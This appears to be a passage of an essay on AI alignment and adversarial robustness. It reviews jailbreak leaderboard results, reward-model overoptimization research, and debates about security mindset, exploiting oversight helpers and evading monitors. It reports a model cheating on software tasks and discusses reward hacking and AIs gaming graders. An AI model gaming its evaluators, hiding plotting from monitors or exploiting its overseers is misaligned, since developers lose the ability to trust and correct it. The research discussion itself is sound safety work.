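*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggested in 2023 that worst-case robustness might keep lagging behind average performance. By 2026 the lag varied greatly between developers. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, found that the latest flagship models scored between roughly 38% and 53% on average performance and from 16 to 93 on resistance to common attacks. Greater capability evidently doesn't bring robustness with it, since GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, came within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 in capability but scored only 47 for security.

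In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four leading models by looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that make a model comply with more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The team tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each model, followed by 500 that experts had put together (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*).

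| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The two models that held up had more than a year of investment in layered safeguards behind them, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). These safeguards combine refusal training with separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and sometimes with monitors that read its reasoning. A newer model is not always safer. Experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did as badly or worse in the other four areas.

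Many jailbreaks could exist even though Timm and colleagues found none in 1,000 random attempts. If the attempts were a fair sample, the share of combinations that work could still be as high as 0.3%. The team counts more than 100 million possible combinations, so as many as 300,000 might work. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. The adversaries that beat the defended Go programs adapted in this way, whereas the programs' defenders could stop fixed attacks with few resources. In 2025 FAR.AI had itself tested an attack designed to defeat layered filters one at a time, which succeeded in 71% of catastrophic-risk scenarios where conventional attacks had always failed.

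F5 Labs reported that on June 12, about a month before FAR.AI's tests, the US Commerce Department suspended all access to Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, and that the government later reversed the decision.

The other model that resisted every attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated on software tasks with no attacker involved. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, caught it cheating at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. If Christiano's two sets of problems were the same, a model this hard for outsiders to misuse should also have been unusually good at doing what its operators wanted.

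## Defend against adversarial optimization, or avoid creating it?

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated without an attacker, and ordinary training can teach a model to cheat. Developers commonly train a language model to get higher scores from a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people would approve of an answer. As Goodfellow warned in 2017, a search for high scores also finds answers that score well only because the scoring model is wrong about them, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

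### How training finds mistakes

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the search gets harder. Human judgments of every answer would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans, and its scores counted as the truth. The team trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then searched for answers that the smaller models rated highly. In the simplest search, called best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The true reward followed this curve:

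R = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the selected answers differ from those the language model normally gives. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The constant a sets how fast the reward rises at first, and b sets how fast the reward model's mistakes reduce the gain.

For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.1, choosing the best of 16 answers gives a true reward of 1.17, compared with 0 for the model's average answer. Choosing from 1,000 gives 1.84, and choosing from 60,000 gives 2.16. The reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to 0 at d = 10, no better than the average answer. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n only up to 60,000 answers, or a d of about 3.2, and reaching d = 5 would take around 200 billion. They still saw the true reward rise and then fall, because b was larger for weaker reward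 models. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself instead of picking among its answers, gave a slightly different curve, d(a − b log d), with the same rise and fall.

Random error can't easily explain the fall. If the score were the true reward plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves of equal width, a search would achieve half the improvement its scores showed, but searching harder would never make the answers worse. Either the noise in real reward models doesn't follow this simple pattern, or the search reaches unusual answers that the reward model consistently overrates.

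Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. The gap between the reward model's score and the true reward was also nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring, since one might expect a more capable model to exploit the reward model more. But both models were tiny by 2026 standards and probably too weak to work out which outputs the reward model would score too highly.

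Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can push with a given amount of human feedback. In their simplified model, the rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the average improvement cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Suppose p is 1%. With 300,000 comparisons the logarithm is about 8.7, so allowing a K above 8.7 doesn't raise the limit and risks the kind of decline that Gao and colleagues saw. With 3 million comparisons the logarithm is 11. Ten times as much feedback therefore raises the largest possible improvement by only about 12%.

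Aouad and colleagues checked this on reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the humans. Their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The experiments suggest that collecting more feedback is a slow way to make a reward model withstand a harder search, but they did not measure how often a frontier model cheats.

### Helpers that the main system can exploit

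From such weaknesses FAR.AI argued, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, that most alignment plans will fail if the main system can exploit its helpers. It rated five kinds of plan by its own judgment:

| Plan | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
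| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AIs | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation followed by amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation is fairly safe because the training only rewards matching what people did, but it only reaches roughly human performance. Amplification goes further by having copies of the imitator work on a question together, as in Christiano's security amplification. The copies have a reason to avoid asking each other questions that would make them fail. They can also identify their own weak points unusually well, and one bad answer could spread to the rest of the work. Developers don't train the main system to pass an auditing tool's checks, but they still create some pressure to pass them if they use the results to decide when to restart training or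 change the settings.

FAR.AI would count adversarial robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could still trick it into giving them 10% more in a trade. Even by this low standard, in 2023 it put the chance of a solution before AI transforms the world at 20%, the chance of a later solution at 45%, and the chance that nobody ever finds one at 35%. It therefore preferred to look for alignment methods that work even when the helper systems are vulnerable.

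A commenter replied that reinforcement learning from human feedback is already such a method. The reward model doesn't have to withstand every attack, because it only has to be right about the answers the main system currently gives. If people keep judging new answers, they will mark down the ones that exploit the reward model's mistakes, and the developers can correct it before continuing. A fragile reward model then requires more human labor but doesn't spoil the result. The commenter thought larger models needed less feedback for this.

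FAR.AI's side partly agreed, but thought the extra labor could be enormous. People can keep up if each correction fixes a whole class of mistakes, but if they have to correct most exploits one by one, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score everything. The problem would be worst when developers want the main system to do better than any human, since this probably takes much more training than bringing out abilities it already has. The system could then exploit the reward model faster than people could correct it.

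The same exchange produced a possible remedy. Developers would train the main system against the current reward model for a while, have people judge the results, and correct the reward model. They would then return to the earlier version of the main system and train it again with the corrected reward model. They would keep the new version only when people approved of the results. That version would have earned no reward for any exploit that people had noticed, but the process would take far more feedback than ordinary training.

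The two sides also disagreed about how much harm an exploited reward model does. The commenter expected it to make products somewhat worse, and thought companies would fix this early for commercial reasons. FAR.AI's side worried that even temporarily rewarding bad behavior could strengthen a part of the system that works against its developers, and that later corrections might train that part to be harder to detect. The emergent misalignment experiments described earlier give this worry some support.

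Fresh feedback works only if people can recognize a bad answer, and Wei Dai had doubted that they could in the case of Christiano's red teams. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, people could still understand what the models of the time were doing by reviewing it directly, although another model's help was sometimes useful for long transcripts. People reviewing a system smarter than themselves could not rely on direct review.

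The commenter also suggested that developers could avoid the robustness problem with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization in such methods too. When GPT-4 judged the outputs, the results followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for the known tendency to reward long answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

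### Avoiding an adversary in the first place

Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the security mindset in alignment, but he doesn't want alignment to depend on defeating an adversary. Arbital illustrates his thinking with the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would do science and make art. Science does reveal patterns that make data easier to compress, but the AI could get much more reward by building devices that encrypt endless strings of zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, and would then compress to almost nothing. The designer's mistake comes to light without any attacker, only because the AI looks for the highest reward it can get.

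Arbital doubts that people could contain a hostile AI much smarter than they are if such a search did produce one. In one of its examples, a builder proves that a program never accepts a wrong password and only ever replies yes or no. The program compares passwords one letter at a time, so it takes slightly longer to refuse a guess that begins correctly, and an attacker who times the refusals can work out the whole password. The proof is sound but does not cover timing. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* reports a more hopeful argument by Christine Peterson and co-authors, that the protection from a formal proof does not depend on how intelligent the attacker is. That is true of the attacks the proof covers, but a smarter attacker is more likely to think of one it leaves out.

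Yudkowsky's rule is therefore never to end up facing a superhuman adversary (in Arbital's words, "The winning move is not to play"). A designer should ask whether the AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, the design is wrong, even if the AI can't do any harm now. Programmers shouldn't run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded and then count on it to fail. Confinement might still be worth having as a backup.

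In 2022 Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, applied this rule to AI systems that look for the plan a grader will rate highest. He compares two children. One wants to work hard and behave well, while the other wants his mother to judge that he does. They act alike when they are young. As the second child gets smarter, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates his plans higher when they involve the teacher, so he spends less time on schoolwork and more time near the gym. Eventually he looks for whatever argument or trick will get her highest rating.

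Turner thinks a better grader won't help, because considering more plans makes the problem worse. Suppose a thousand plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest rating will, on average, look 3.2 points better than it is. With a million plans, it will look 4.9 points better. A person comparing three options makes the same sort of error, but it is small and rarely disastrous. Turner is criticizing AIs that care about the grade. He doesn't object to using a grader during training to make an AI care about the real goal. His argument doesn't settle whether such training would make the AI care about that goal or about the grades themselves.

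Ben Pace's *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) argues that researchers can make AI systems more useful and easier to understand without making them more secure. Pace imagines a prison where prisoners work in offices. If guards watch one office block, they can reward good work there and punish anyone who digs a tunnel, but the prisoners may dig in another block. Similarly, a tool that reveals part of an AI's reasoning could improve the AI's work while any plotting moves to a part that nobody can read.

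Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whose views Pace was discussing, agreed that this would follow if a system suddenly became vastly smarter than people. But he expected gradual progress, in which people could align a slightly smarter system and use it to help design the next one, so that no powerful adversary ever arose. Developers would still need a very reliable detector for dangerous tendencies. If they used it before a hostile AI existed, it would have to handle accidents, which is much easier than handling an AI that is trying to evade it.

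Another participant pointed out that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating powerful adversaries, and thinks that doing so is most of the difficulty of alignment. Shah accepted this. The remaining disagreement was about how easily a system might become an adversary by accident. Shah hoped to see non-catastrophic failures first and learn from them, and he expected AI systems to pick up common sense and caution from people. He agreed that a safety method that worked even if capabilities suddenly jumped would be better, but he thought it would take much longer to develop.

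### Where the adversary is

Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) makes the strongest challenge to the comparison with security. Pope argues that a security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But an alignment technique that gives an AI good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because the training process doesn't change to defeat it. He accepts that users attack finished models, but notes that ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations toward jailbreaking itself.

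Pope also denies that good values require perfect robustness. Any human, however moral, would act badly under enough pain, hunger or exhaustion. We don't conclude that everyone is misaligned, because people generally try to stay out of such situations. Pope thinks it is far easier to create an AI that tries to avoid manipulation than one that nobody can manipulate. If he is right, a successful jailbreak may be poor evidence of what the AI is trying to do, which would weaken Christiano's case for treating attacks as early signs of misalignment.

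One critic answered that the AI system itself can be intelligent, as well as its malicious users: "The call is coming from inside the house!" Pope replied that the laws governing training do not "think back", but he agreed that a misaligned AI would, and that the security mindset would be appropriate for dealing with one. The critic agreed that training isn't trying to trick anyone, but thought that most choices of training data and of the score that training maximizes would produce a misaligned AI. On this view, developers need the security mindset before any hostile AI exists, to avoid making one. Pope thinks it is much easier to make choices that produce an aligned AI, partly because large language models learn from their initial training how to interpret limited instructions sensibly.

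The critic and Pope agree about hostile users and hostile AIs but disagree about training. The reward-model experiments show that a search can behave like an attacker without reasoning about its target. Suppose a reward model judges 99% of answers correctly and gives the other 1% undeserved top marks. A program that picks the highest-scoring of four answers will pick a bad one about 4% of the time, and a program that picks from 1,000 will do so more than 99.99% of the time. The 99% success rate collapses, as in Pope's security example, although nothing adapted and nobody was hostile.

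This means that a technique's success rate in ordinary training is a poor guide to how it will perform when developers optimize much harder. It does not refute Pope, who was talking about techniques for instilling values, and who doubts that training normally produces an AI that wants to maximize its reward. Gao and colleagues also found that a moderate search improved answers.

Another of Pope's arguments against the comparison seems harder to answer. People in computer security can usually tell whether an attack has worked, but alignment researchers often disagree about what a supposed break means. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training AIs to value human happiness by rewarding them when people's faces and voices showed it. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that the plan would work, but he doesn't think this objection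 breaks it, because the objection assumes that a trained AI will seek the maximum of its reward. Nobody can test that assumption on a superhuman AI the way a bank can test whether a stolen password opens an account.

### The essay's influence

Christiano's essay is cited less often than the popularity of its theme might suggest. The clearest citation after MIRI's 2016 newsletter is in *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, which calls the essay "Security and Alignment", quotes its premises, and looks for other security practices that could help with alignment. One is the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program access only to what its job requires. Another is preventing Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many participants. People who know how to do this might also know how to stop AIs from colluding when they are supposed to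 check each other. The 2023 series also reports that Goodfellow expected solving security problems to lead to a solution to alignment problems, which goes further than what he said in his 2017 talk.

Other authors drew on different work by Christiano. FAR.AI refers to security amplification when it discusses how one bad answer could spread, and Redwood Research ran its experiment with injured characters at his suggestion. Pace says he is often paraphrasing Christiano and Yudkowsky, but the passages he quotes on AI systems that seek influence come from *What failure looks like*, a later essay by Christiano. Turner builds on Yudkowsky's rule against creating adversaries, and Pope argues against Yudkowsky's version of the security mindset.

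Christiano took much of his view from Goodfellow and linked it to Yudkowsky's, so a later author who compares alignment with security could have got the idea from any of the three, or directly from computer security. Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to safety, for example, includes monitoring and access restrictions to limit the harm a misaligned model could do. These are standard security measures, so their use is not evidence that Christiano's essay inspired them.
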